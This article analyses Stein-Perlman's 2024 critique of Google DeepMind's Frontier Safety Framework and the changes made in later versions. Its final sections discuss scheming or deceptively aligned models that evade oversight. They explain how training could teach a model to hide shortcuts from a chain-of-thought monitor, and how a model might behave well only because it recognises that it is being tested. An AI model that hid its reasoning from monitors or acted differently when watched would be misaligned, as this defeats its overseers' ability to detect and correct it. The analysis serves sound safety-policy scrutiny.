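# Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 critique of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and what the later versions changed

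## The May 2024 framework and the objections to it

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework is its plan for detecting and mitigating severe risks from its most capable AI models. The next day Zach Stein-Perlman, who was then tracking the safety practices of AI companies, published a critique of it on the forum LessWrong. DeepMind has revised the framework three times since.

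The framework is a responsible scaling policy, a published policy that sets the safeguards a company must have according to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses the phrase as the name of its own policy.) People don't have to agree on when a model will be able to help an amateur build a biological weapon, because the company names that capability in advance, tests for it at intervals, and states what protection it would need once a model gets close.

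The idea of a frontier AI safety policy dates from 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, the nonprofit that introduced the concept, later counted twelve developers with such a policy. DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt one, after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 newsletter analysis.

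### How version 1.0 worked

The procedure in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had three steps, and the first was to define thresholds. DeepMind's researchers took a field such as biosecurity, worked out the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm there, and asked what a model would need to be able to do, at a minimum, to play its part. That minimum is a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a capability threshold at which a model could pose heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. Version 1.0 had seven of them:

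| Domain | CCL | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and spend them on rented hardware to run more copies of itself |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Give a non-expert significant help in developing known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Give someone with a PhD or more significant help in developing new ones |
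| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Carry out opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine learning R&D level 1 | Speed up AI research significantly at a leading lab, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
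| Machine learning R&D | Machine learning R&D level 2 | "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" |

DeepMind framed all seven thresholds around people misusing a model, including the autonomy threshold, which a reader might assume is about a model acting on its own initiative.

The second step was testing models with early warning evaluations, which DeepMind planned as a way to signal when a model is nearing a CCL. It aimed to run them every time a model's effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

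DeepMind meant to set the tests so that a model would pass them at least a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, before reaching the CCL. The safety buffer is therefore as wide as the gap between tests. Suppose a model would reach some CCL at 36 units of effective compute. It must then pass the early warning tests by 6 units at the latest. If DeepMind tests it at 5.9 units, it may not pass, and the next scheduled test falls at about 35 units. In this worst case, the warning comes just before the threshold, leaving little time to put safeguards in place.

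The third step was a response plan. DeepMind would draw it up once a model reached the thresholds in the early warning tests, based on the test results and how it intended to deploy the model. The plan would use two kinds of mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Deployment mitigations limit the harm from a model in use. If a model reached the thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, DeepMind wrote, it would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests.

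The framework had five security levels, from 0 (standard industry controls such as multi-factor authentication) to 4 (almost no one can access the weights). It also had four deployment levels, from 0 (ordinary safety training and filters) to 3 (high confidence that nobody can reach the dangerous capability, which DeepMind called an open research problem). These levels are numbered independently of the CCLs, so a "level 1" capability does not call for "level 1" security.

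In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented the framework as an exploratory first attempt, which DeepMind aimed to implement fully by early 2025. They said the risks it addressed were beyond the reach of models at the time. They also warned that stronger mitigations could slow innovation and reduce access, and wrote that DeepMind would weigh benefits against risks when choosing mitigations.

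### Stein-Perlman's post

That spring, Stein-Perlman had launched AI Lab Watch, a website that listed what frontier AI companies should do for safety and scored them on it. Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. He had also worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues on a 2023 review that found leading AI companies falling short of the UK government's list of best practices.

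In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, published on the day of the release, Stein-Perlman linked to the announcement and wondered whether the document deserved to be called a responsible scaling policy. His full critique, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), followed on 18 May, three days before governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit. He guessed that DeepMind had rushed to publish something before the summit. He said he had heard, without giving a source, that its safety team had better and more detailed plans, and he hoped these were still being polished and had not been vetoed by the company's leadership.

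Stein-Perlman's main argument for the claim in his title was that version 1.0 contained no commitments. He also objected that the document did not link particular safeguards to particular test results or explain how DeepMind would turn the CCLs into tests. He said it left unclear whether "deployment" covered Google's own internal use of a model, and that its deployment safeguards dealt only with misuse, in little detail. The security levels focused on which developers could access the weights, and DeepMind put its current security at level 0. He also found no outside evaluation and no promise to publish results or to announce when a model had crossed a threshold.

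Stein-Perlman did like parts of the framework. He thought the risk categories were good, and that the CCL definitions, though short on detail, picked out the right dimensions of risk within each. The details of the evaluation plans also seemed reasonable to him, which he said was unsurprising, since DeepMind had published a good paper on testing for dangerous capabilities two months earlier. Dragan and colleagues described that work as a suite of tests, tried on DeepMind's own leading models, with methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. A DeepMind employee replied under the post that the technical report on Gemini 1.5, then a current Google model, already included results from such tests. So DeepMind was testing, and publishing at least some results, before it had a framework in force.

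### Were the thresholds too high?

Stein-Perlman worried less about the choice of categories than about the thresholds, which he wrote "feel high". Six of the seven CCLs seemed to him like capabilities that would be a very big deal in ordinary terms, and about four seemed like a big deal for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

Stein-Perlman stopped short of calling the CCLs too high, because that depends on what the company does before and after a model reaches them. A high threshold does little harm if the company already safeguards models well below it, but could be reckless if the company does almost nothing until a model reaches it. Version 1.0 did not specify which safeguards went with which CCL, so he thought a reader could not tell which case applied.

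One commenter, who had independently reached the same "weak and unambitious" verdict, was less willing to suspend judgement. All but one of these thresholds were labelled "level 1", which the commenter took as a hint that DeepMind would require little beyond its existing safeguards until a model reached them. The commenter guessed that existing defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) would not prevent substantial risk from a model slightly below the first biosecurity thresholds.

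The label is doubtful evidence, because the numbers only rank CCLs within a domain and the early warning tests were supposed to prompt a response plan before a model reached any of them. But the commenter's worry about models that are dangerous while still short of a CCL does not depend on the label. In May 2024, readers had little information on this point beyond the general description of safety training and filters at deployment level 0. Sixteen months later, Google DeepMind (2025) addressed it by stating that it continued to apply safety and security mitigations before models reach particular CCLs, as part of normal development.

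### The other companies

Stein-Perlman ended with short verdicts on the rest of the industry. He gave little justification for them and acknowledged that there was no consensus on them. He called Anthropic's policy promising so far, though it lacked "the all-important evals and safety practices for ASL-4". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of increasing danger and matching precautions, and ASL-4 was the lowest level whose details Anthropic had not yet specified.

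Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's equivalent, a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, unpromising. Its thresholds were "way too high" and it did not address internal deployment. OpenAI might also have to share its models with Microsoft regardless of what the framework required, and it had released GPT-4o without the risk scorecard that was supposed to go with it.

Meta had nothing like a responsible scaling policy, although it had begun testing its Llama 3 models for some dangerous capabilities. Microsoft described capability thresholds and a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Stein-Perlman thought both sounded good, but Microsoft had published so little about them that he could not tell whether its reviews covered dangerous capabilities.

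A second commenter thought this was too lenient on Anthropic. In their view, OpenAI had made inadequate commitments about models more dangerous than ASL-3, while Anthropic had avoided the same criticism by making none. Calling Anthropic's policy promising and OpenAI's unpromising might therefore reward a company for omitting the hardest part. The commenter also said that OpenAI's document had given them a much better idea of how the company planned to handle risk, and that they expected to find Anthropic's thresholds too high as well once Anthropic published them.

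Stein-Perlman replied that he and the commenter disagreed. He found Anthropic's ASL-3 reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds and commitments unreasonable. He emphasized that Anthropic's policy treated internal deployment like external deployment, whereas OpenAI's had almost no protections for internal use. But he agreed that Anthropic's policy would be at least as bad as OpenAI's if ASL-4 turned out to have a high threshold or poor commitments. He also accepted as fair the commenter's less favorable description of Anthropic's policy as an initial policy with few hard commitments.

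Part of the dispute is about whether the grade should judge current commitments or predict later ones. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic at least knew and said there was a big hole in its policy, and that this mattered little for judging its current commitments but a lot for predicting later ones. "Promising" is a prediction, but if the grade is for the text that existed in May 2024, the commenter's complaint seems largely right, with internal deployment as the main exception.

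Anthropic remains narrowly ahead in later rankings. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, ranked Anthropic first in five of six domains and OpenAI first in the other, risk assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the overall grades as C+ for Anthropic and C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta had climbed to fourth. The index covers much more than these policies, so it can't settle the 2024 argument about them.

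### Mowshowitz's review

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI, reviewed version 1.0 in June 2024 and agreed that it was weak and unambitious. But he began by thanking DeepMind, arguing that even a highly incomplete framework was far better than none because outsiders could read and criticise it.

He was blunter and more specific than Stein-Perlman about the thresholds. A model reaching the autonomy or cyber enablement CCLs would be an emergency, in his view, and one reaching the biosecurity CCLs probably would be too if it fell into the wrong hands. He equated machine learning R&D level 2 with the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control. He considered cyber autonomy less severe, somewhere between "medium" and "high" on OpenAI's scale. He also complained that DeepMind had described levels of mitigation without any plan for when to use each one.

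He also questioned the testing interval, which Stein-Perlman had reported without complaint. By his account, Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI at every twofold increase, and DeepMind at every sixfold increase, the widest interval of the three. All three companies were assuming that capabilities grow smoothly with compute, and wider intervals depend more on that assumption. If a capability arrives in a jump, a model could go past a CCL between two tests. This seems the most useful technical point in his review, given how thin DeepMind's buffer becomes in the worst case.

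Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's document less harshly than Stein-Perlman did. He thought it would be pretty good if the company followed its spirit, but he doubted that OpenAI would, citing promises he believed it had already broken. He credited DeepMind for a framework that applied to all of Google, whereas OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft, which OpenAI's framework did not bind. He was surprised that DeepMind's framework had no threshold for persuasion, which DeepMind had already tested in its models. One reader replied that persuasion was much less likely than the listed capabilities to enable extreme risks and should not be a priority.

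### The versions so far

Both reviews concern version 1.0 only. Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website:

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024.
- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels for the CCLs.
- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025. Google DeepMind sharpened the CCL definitions and described its risk assessment in more detail.
- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

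Version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). There were no reports of a later version by early December.

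## Whether test results oblige Google to act

Stein-Perlman's charge that version 1.0 contained no commitments was partly about its wording. He noted that DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". He thought a company should ideally make hard commitments, also describe what it expected to do, and clearly separate the two. He found plans alone helpful, but did not think DeepMind should get much credit for them.

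The choice of verbs is fairly weak evidence, because Google DeepMind also wrote in version 1.0 that it "will define" early warning evaluations and "will formulate a response plan" when a model passes them. One could read these statements as promises.

Stein-Perlman's stronger point was that version 1.0 was too imprecise for DeepMind to commit to it even if it wanted to. DeepMind could have promised to run tests on a schedule, but replacing every "aim" with "commit" would not have committed it to the right safeguards after a worrying result, because it had not specified which safeguards went with which result.

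Version 1.0 also fell short of DeepMind's own account of what such a policy should contain. Its first page lists "prepare and articulate mitigation plans in advance" as one of the core components. But under future work, DeepMind wrote that it would match the CCLs to levels of safeguards once it understood the risks better. Stein-Perlman worried that this might happen only after a model had passed the early warning tests, since that was when DeepMind planned to write its response plan.

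### The hold clause

The passage in version 1.0 that comes closest to a commitment describes what DeepMind "would put on hold" if safeguards were not ready in time. Stein-Perlman's post does not discuss it. Google DeepMind said the purpose was to prevent any model from reaching a CCL without appropriate security, and to prevent anyone from deploying a model at a CCL without appropriate deployment mitigations.

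This suggests that a test result had some consequences in version 1.0. If DeepMind had released a model at a CCL with only its ordinary filters, critics could have cited the passage against it. But version 1.0 didn't specify which safeguards each CCL required, so "appropriate" meant little, and DeepMind would have decided what was appropriate when the time came. It could also have satisfied the clause without pausing anything, for instance by running more precise tests.

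That alternative has a legitimate use. DeepMind wanted the early warning tests to go off well before a model reached a CCL, so some alarms would come from models that were still far from dangerous, and a more precise test is a sensible response to such an alarm. But DeepMind set no limit on how long it could keep testing while training continued, which also makes the alternative a loophole. The hold clause makes "no commitments" seem slightly too strong as a description of version 1.0, but it does not resolve the complaint about missing safeguards.

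### DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind employee who helped develop version 1.0, replied that testing was already under way. He wrote that DeepMind preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix problems first, because the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to change. He also said he was happy that Google's and DeepMind's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make.

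This reply has some merit, because a company that expects to keep its promises has a reason to make few of them while it is still learning which tests work. The reply also implies that the language should become firmer once the trial is over, which readers can check against the later versions. The trial seems to have ended by February 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that it had used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0.

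### When DeepMind tests

The most concrete part of version 1.0 was the testing schedule, but the sixfold safety buffer depends on how well DeepMind sets the pass mark for the early warning tests.

Suppose DeepMind tests a model at 1, 6 and 36 units of effective compute, and the model would reach a CCL at 30. The tests should trigger a warning by 5 units, a sixth of 30. If they do, DeepMind catches the model at 6 units, and compute would have to rise another fivefold to reach the CCL. But if the researchers made the tests somewhat too hard, the warning might not trigger until 10 units. The model would then trigger no warning at 6 units, and DeepMind wouldn't test it again until 36, when it would already be past the CCL. (The three-monthly tests might catch it sooner if DeepMind is fine-tuning the model in the meantime.) To set the pass mark correctly, the researchers have to estimate where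 the CCL lies before any model has reached it.

Stein-Perlman objected that the schedule did not mention tests during deployment. A model can become more capable after release without changes to its weights, because people find better prompts and build better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. Shah called the omission "just poor wording" and said DeepMind had meant "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" to cover such improvements too. Stein-Perlman welcomed the clarification and added it to his post.

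Google DeepMind partly allowed for the problem in a footnote to version 1.0, which included in a model's capabilities anything it could do after reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding. Repeated testing is still needed to catch improvements that testers can't foresee.

### What the later versions require

The chain from test to safeguard changed at several points:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
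|---|---|---|---|---|
| When DeepMind tests | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | "Regularly" | For a new model's first external deployment, and again after a material gain in capability | As in 3.0, if the gain could also undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |
| If safeguards are not ready | DeepMind "would" pause or add protocols | The response plan "may involve" a pause | No pause clause | No pause clause |
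| Before release of a model at a misuse CCL | "Appropriate" safeguards | Approved safety case, for general availability | Approved safety case, for external deployment | Approved assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case |

Across the three versions, the wording about testing became firmer, but the numbers disappeared. Google DeepMind was "aiming to evaluate" its models in version 1.0. It wrote "we intend to evaluate" in version 2.0 and "we conduct a risk assessment" in version 3.0.

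One clear advantage of tying tests to releases is that outsiders can see when a company releases a model. They would struggle to work out the model's effective compute, which includes improvements in algorithms that only the company can measure well. But readers could also see from the old schedule how wide the safety buffer was supposed to be. In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes alert thresholds (the results, or other evidence, that trigger a closer look) as set "marginally earlier than our CCLs". If "marginally" has its usual meaning, this margin is much thinner than a factor of six. DeepMind does reserve the option to test more often or adjust the thresholds when progress is fast.

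These versions partly answer Stein-Perlman's objection about tests during deployment. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that it continues to reassess a model until it retires that model or deploys a more capable one. However, it starts a fresh assessment when there is a new version of the model, and relies on monitoring after release to detect whether outsiders have found a better way to use an old version.

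#### Safety cases

The biggest improvement is the rule on safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, open to assessment, that a model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. In version 1.0, DeepMind mentioned safety cases only at deployment level 2, which it did not assign to any CCL. In version 2.0, it extended the procedure to every misuse CCL, so that general availability "takes place only after" an internal governance body has found the safety case adequate for each CCL the model has reached.

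When DeepMind concludes from testing that a model has reached a misuse CCL, it may not release the model to the public until the review is complete. Version 2.0 applied this rule only to general availability, meaning public release without significant restrictions on users or uses, so a restricted preview could go ahead without an approved safety case. Version 3.0 mostly closed this gap by extending the rule to external deployments.

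Google DeepMind still does not specify in advance which safeguards a model will need. It lists safeguards it may use, such as user verification, monitoring and patching jailbreaks, and factors that the safety case could consider. It acknowledges in version 3.1 that specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached" (T/CCL is its shorthand for either kind of threshold). It explains that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier.

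That is a fair reason for not fixing the methods two years ahead, but a weaker one for not fixing the result they must achieve. At deployment level 2 in version 1.0, DeepMind had proposed safeguards to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount", with a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) checking them before release. DeepMind derived the version 2.0 procedure from this level but left out the prespecified amount. Such a target would have answered much of Stein-Perlman's complaint without tying DeepMind to any particular filter or monitoring system.

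#### The end of the hold clause

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that if available mitigations might not be sufficient, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". "May" is weaker than "would", but the sentence does not include extra testing as an alternative to a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such passage.

Losing the explicit commitment to a hold matters less for releases than for continued development, because a model at a misuse CCL still cannot be released without an adequate safety case. In both 3.0 and 3.1, DeepMind requires deployment mitigations against misuse only for external deployment. Further development depends only on security, meaning that the model weights should have the recommended level of protection or another level that DeepMind considers adequate. This implies that DeepMind should not keep developing a model whose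 weights it cannot protect, whereas version 1.0 stated that it would stop or do something else to keep such a model from reaching the CCL.

The purpose of response plans has also changed. In the version 3.1 glossary, Google DeepMind describes them as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL". A model that sets off an alert but falls short of the CCL can therefore be released while DeepMind prepares for its successor.

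### Clauses that leave room for judgement

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this made the entire framework optional as long as some competitor had no equivalent. In version 3.0, DeepMind kept only a milder statement, that its adoption of some mitigations would not protect society effectively unless other relevant companies gave similar protection. It no longer offers other companies' inaction as a reason for not adopting the safeguards.

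Version 3.0 had a different problem. Google DeepMind introduced its criteria for accepting the risk from a model that had reached a CCL with the words "if, for example", which made the criteria only examples. A model that met none of them might still be acceptable on grounds that DeepMind had not listed. DeepMind removed "for example" in version 3.1, so the criteria now read as a definite test. This edit probably matters more than several of the longer additions in the same version.

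The criteria still leave DeepMind a lot of discretion. When it judges whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider what other companies have released. For example, DeepMind writes in version 3.1 that if rival models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, the risk added by its own release "is likely low".

This is often right about a single release. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the least protected model that is good enough, and strict filters on another model will not stop them. But every company can reason the same way, and then they all end up only as careful as the least careful one. The comparison also makes the framework less predictable, because the safeguards a model at a given CCL will need depend on what competitors have released by then. DeepMind does not list this comparison among the factors for deployment safeguards at the machine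 learning R&D CCLs, though it allows a similar one for security at every CCL.

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind's plan for responding to an alert "may include updating the alert threshold" if the risks remain acceptable and the model remains distant from the CCL. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the response plan for a model that had set off an alert but was still quite distant from a CCL might include more capability tests.

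Changing the threshold will sometimes be right. Models get better at tests for reasons that have little to do with real danger, and a threshold that every new model reaches is useless. The worry is that the company changing the threshold also wants to release the model, and can make the change after seeing the result. Publishing the old and new thresholds together, with the reasons for the change, would remove much of this worry. Google DeepMind acknowledges more generally that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and says that it weighs safety against innovation.

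### The lower threshold for CBRN

In version 3.1, DeepMind set a TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and threats, below the existing CCL. Both levels concern "uplift", the extra help a model gives people or groups with low to medium resources, compared with having no generative AI. A model reaches the CCL if this help results in additional expected harm at a severe scale, and the TCL if the help creates a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

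At the TCL, DeepMind must assess the residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place), and an internal body must find it acceptable before external deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a proportionate process that begins before a model reaches a CCL. It is lighter than the process at the CCL. DeepMind does not require a safety case or recommend a particular security level at the TCL, and it defines alert thresholds only for CCLs.

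The TCL partly addresses the concern, raised in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, about models that are dangerous despite falling just short of a biosecurity threshold. Before version 3.1, the framework did not require formal approval of safeguards for such a model, regardless of what DeepMind did as part of normal development. It now requires that approval, at least for CBRN. The other misuse domains, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, have no TCL.

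How much the TCL adds depends on the boundary between "significant" and "severe", and Google DeepMind defines neither word in the glossary. The CBRN threshold in version 2.0 referred to a "mass casualty event", which is more concrete, but DeepMind dropped that phrase in version 3.0.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set off an alert in cybersecurity. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that mitigations remained active. (A model card is a short document about a model's abilities, limits and test results.)

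When a model triggers an alert, DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. The framework did not require an approved safety case before Gemini 3.1 Pro's release because Google judged that the model had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. Model cards only summarise such judgements. For full results and mitigation plans, Google DeepMind directs readers to separate safety reports, such as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on an earlier model.

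Google released Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described this as withholding Google's most powerful model from the public for the time being. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

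So Google delayed a general release under a version of the framework that had no clause requiring a delay. Version 3.1 would have required one if Argon had reached a misuse threshold and Google had not yet approved the remaining risk. But a company can also stage a release voluntarily, so the delay alone does not show whether those conditions were met. Version 3.1 also has an exception that fits small releases of this kind. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers would accept the risk even assuming the model had reached a threshold. This seems reasonable, since it replaces a test with a pessimistic assumption.

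Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, describes the company's assessments at length. It covers both the CBRN CCL and the new TCL, and includes tests of how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of it.

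The finding on AI research concerns the lower machine learning R&D CCL, which works differently from the other thresholds. In version 2.0, a model reached this CCL if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 removed "can" and the example, so a model now reaches the CCL only once it has sped up progress. Google DeepMind may judge this from its own research as well as from tests. Real research is better evidence than a benchmark, but relying on it makes early warning harder, because a model doesn't reach the CCL until the acceleration has happened.

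## Internal use, misaligned models and stolen weights

Some risks from an AI model arise before its release, so safeguards that start at release come too late to address them. The company's own staff can already be using the model by then. If they use it to write code and run experiments for its successor, research may move faster than people can check it. The model might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The tools and permissions that make it useful for research would then help it act against them. A thief could also copy the model's weights before release.

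### What "deployment" meant

Stein-Perlman complained that DeepMind had not specified in version 1.0 whether "deployment" included internal deployment. He thought this mattered because a lot of the risk might come from a company using its models to develop AI. About two weeks earlier, he had sent a senior DeepMind employee advice on avoiding ambiguities in such policies, and this issue was the first item.

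Shah replied that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, because most AI researchers use the word that way. He pointed out that DeepMind mentioned internal use at deployment level 2, and said that many of the thresholds, including those for machine learning R&D, would require thinking about it.

At that level, Google DeepMind proposed limited safeguards against "inappropriate internal access" to a dangerous capability. For example, Google might log and automatically monitor its staff's heavy use of the model. Stein-Perlman replied that this sounded like a measure against misuse, and that he was more worried about a model scheming (secretly working against its developers) and escaping while the company used it for AI development. Shah agreed that the deployment safeguards dealt only with misuse, as did the whole framework. He wrote that DeepMind had started there because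 deliberate misuse seemed likely to appear first. Version 1.0 listed misaligned AI as a possible topic for future work.

A log of who queried a dangerous model may expose a rogue employee. Checking access would not catch a scheming model, however, because the employee using it would be honest and authorized. Deployment level 3, with its "highly restricted and monitored internal use", comes closer to what Stein-Perlman wanted, but DeepMind did not assign either level to any CCL.

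Other commenters debated whether companies should use such models internally at all. One did not expect any company to resist using a model that could do AI research autonomously, because competitive pressure would be intense. Another agreed with the prediction but thought companies did not need to hold back. This commenter guessed that a very careful company could deploy models at Anthropic's ASL-4 with less than a 5% risk, mostly through control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to defeat them, but that getting below 1% would probably take something stronger. The first commenter doubted companies would be careful enough, and thought more than a year of dedicated safety work might be needed first.

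These percentages are guesses, but both commenters expected internal use to happen. If they are right, the important part of a policy is what it requires the company to do before internal use starts.

### Misalignment enters the framework

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. It did not say how likely this was. It also removed the autonomy CCL, saying that the new section covered most of the advanced risk that had motivated that CCL.

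The section had two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out steps towards a goal:

- **Level 1.** The model has enough situational awareness (it can work out relevant details of its setting and use them) and stealth (it can get around basic oversight) that DeepMind cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control without extra safeguards.
- **Level 2.** DeepMind cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

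For level 1, DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For level 2, DeepMind was still researching safeguards and had none yet.

DeepMind planned to argue that a model was safe in one of two ways. It could show that the model was incapable of substantially undermining human control. If it couldn't, it could show that the monitor would catch malicious behaviour, and check this with a control evaluation, a red-teaming exercise that tests the safeguards. Once neither argument worked, the model would count as level 2. The case for safety had to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". This requirement addresses Stein-Perlman's worry about scheming much more directly than a log of internal access does.

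However, DeepMind described this as what "AI developers should" do, and kept machine learning R&D in the misuse category. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only for general availability, so Google could still have used a model at a machine learning R&D CCL throughout the company without one.

Version 3.0 resolved much of the 2024 objection about internal use and was the most important answer to it. Google DeepMind made machine learning R&D a separate category and required the safety case to be approved before both external deployments and "large scale internal deployments" at those CCLs. It reasoned that such capabilities could help a model undermine human control and could also encourage companies to deploy models more widely.

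DeepMind's language on misalignment itself became weaker in version 3.0. In version 2.0, DeepMind had called monitoring "an effective mitigation" at level 1. In version 3.0, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation", described the section as "illustrative only", and set no criteria for accepting the risk. DeepMind may have been right to be less confident in monitoring, but that was not a reason to leave out the criteria.

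### High-risk internal use and the new threshold

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced "large scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment, which it defines as use by Google employees that could enable severe threat scenarios. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning R&D.

Purpose is probably a better criterion than scale. One model with permission to change Google's security systems could do more damage than thousands of copies summarising documents. But scale is easier to measure, and Google now has to judge in advance which uses are dangerous. If all its AI researchers use a coding assistant for most of the day, that is clearly large-scale use, but it is much harder to say when it becomes automating machine learning R&D.

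DeepMind also turned the first instrumental reasoning level into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, with an almost identical definition. When a model reaches this level, DeepMind will now periodically assess its misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If DeepMind finds the risk from internal deployment unacceptable without more safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, it will apply them. External deployments and high-risk internal ones also need approval first. This is a clear improvement on the earlier section, which was illustrative and had no acceptance criteria.

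Strangely, though, this threshold is a TCL. DeepMind uses TCLs for significant but not severe harm, yet a model reaches this one when DeepMind cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Because the threshold is a TCL, the model needs a risk assessment but not a safety case.

DeepMind has removed the second instrumental reasoning level, which set the threshold for when monitoring stops being enough. Above the TCL, it relies on the machine learning R&D CCLs, which depend on how much a model contributes to AI research. Perhaps it expects models to become good at research and at evading oversight at the same time. If a model became good at evasion first, it would remain at the TCL, and DeepMind would have to detect through its periodic assessments that the monitoring no longer worked.

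Training could also accidentally undermine the monitoring. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. The monitor would then detect fewer shortcuts, and the model would appear to have improved. Version 3.1 has no rule against such training.

DeepMind can also accept the risk at the TCL if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" for significant harm. This makes sense in principle, because the goal of alignment research is a highly capable model with no inclination to cause harm. But that judgement is hard to support with evidence, because a model with good situational awareness may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Tests of a model's inclinations are therefore least reliable for the models at this threshold.

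One set of tests measures these abilities directly, with five challenges for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. Its designers expected models to pass most of the challenges in each group before becoming capable of scheming. Models of the Gemini 2.5 generation passed two of the stealth challenges and three of the situational awareness challenges. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what Gemini 4 can do.

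### What remains exempt

Under version 3.1, the rules on deployment safeguards still do not cover further development at any threshold, or internal deployment at the misuse thresholds. Google DeepMind says that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already address the risk of insider misuse. That is plausible, since Google can vet its employees but not the public, but it does not address Stein-Perlman's concern. A model at the cyber CCL could be unusually good at attacking the systems that contain it, and background checks on staff would not help with that. Such a model would face a misalignment review only if it had also reached the TCL or a machine learning R&D CCL.

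DeepMind must carry out a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, but version 3.1 sets no equivalent deadline for internal use. The rule on high-risk internal deployment applies once a model has reached a threshold, but Google may not yet know that it has. DeepMind writes that it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, so it may well test earlier. For the lower machine learning R&D CCL, some delay is unavoidable, because a model reaches it through internal use that comes before the review.

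One commenter pointed out in 2024 that getting everyone to comply with a rule could be quite difficult, because a company might have several major teams and dozens of research projects fine-tuning highly capable models.

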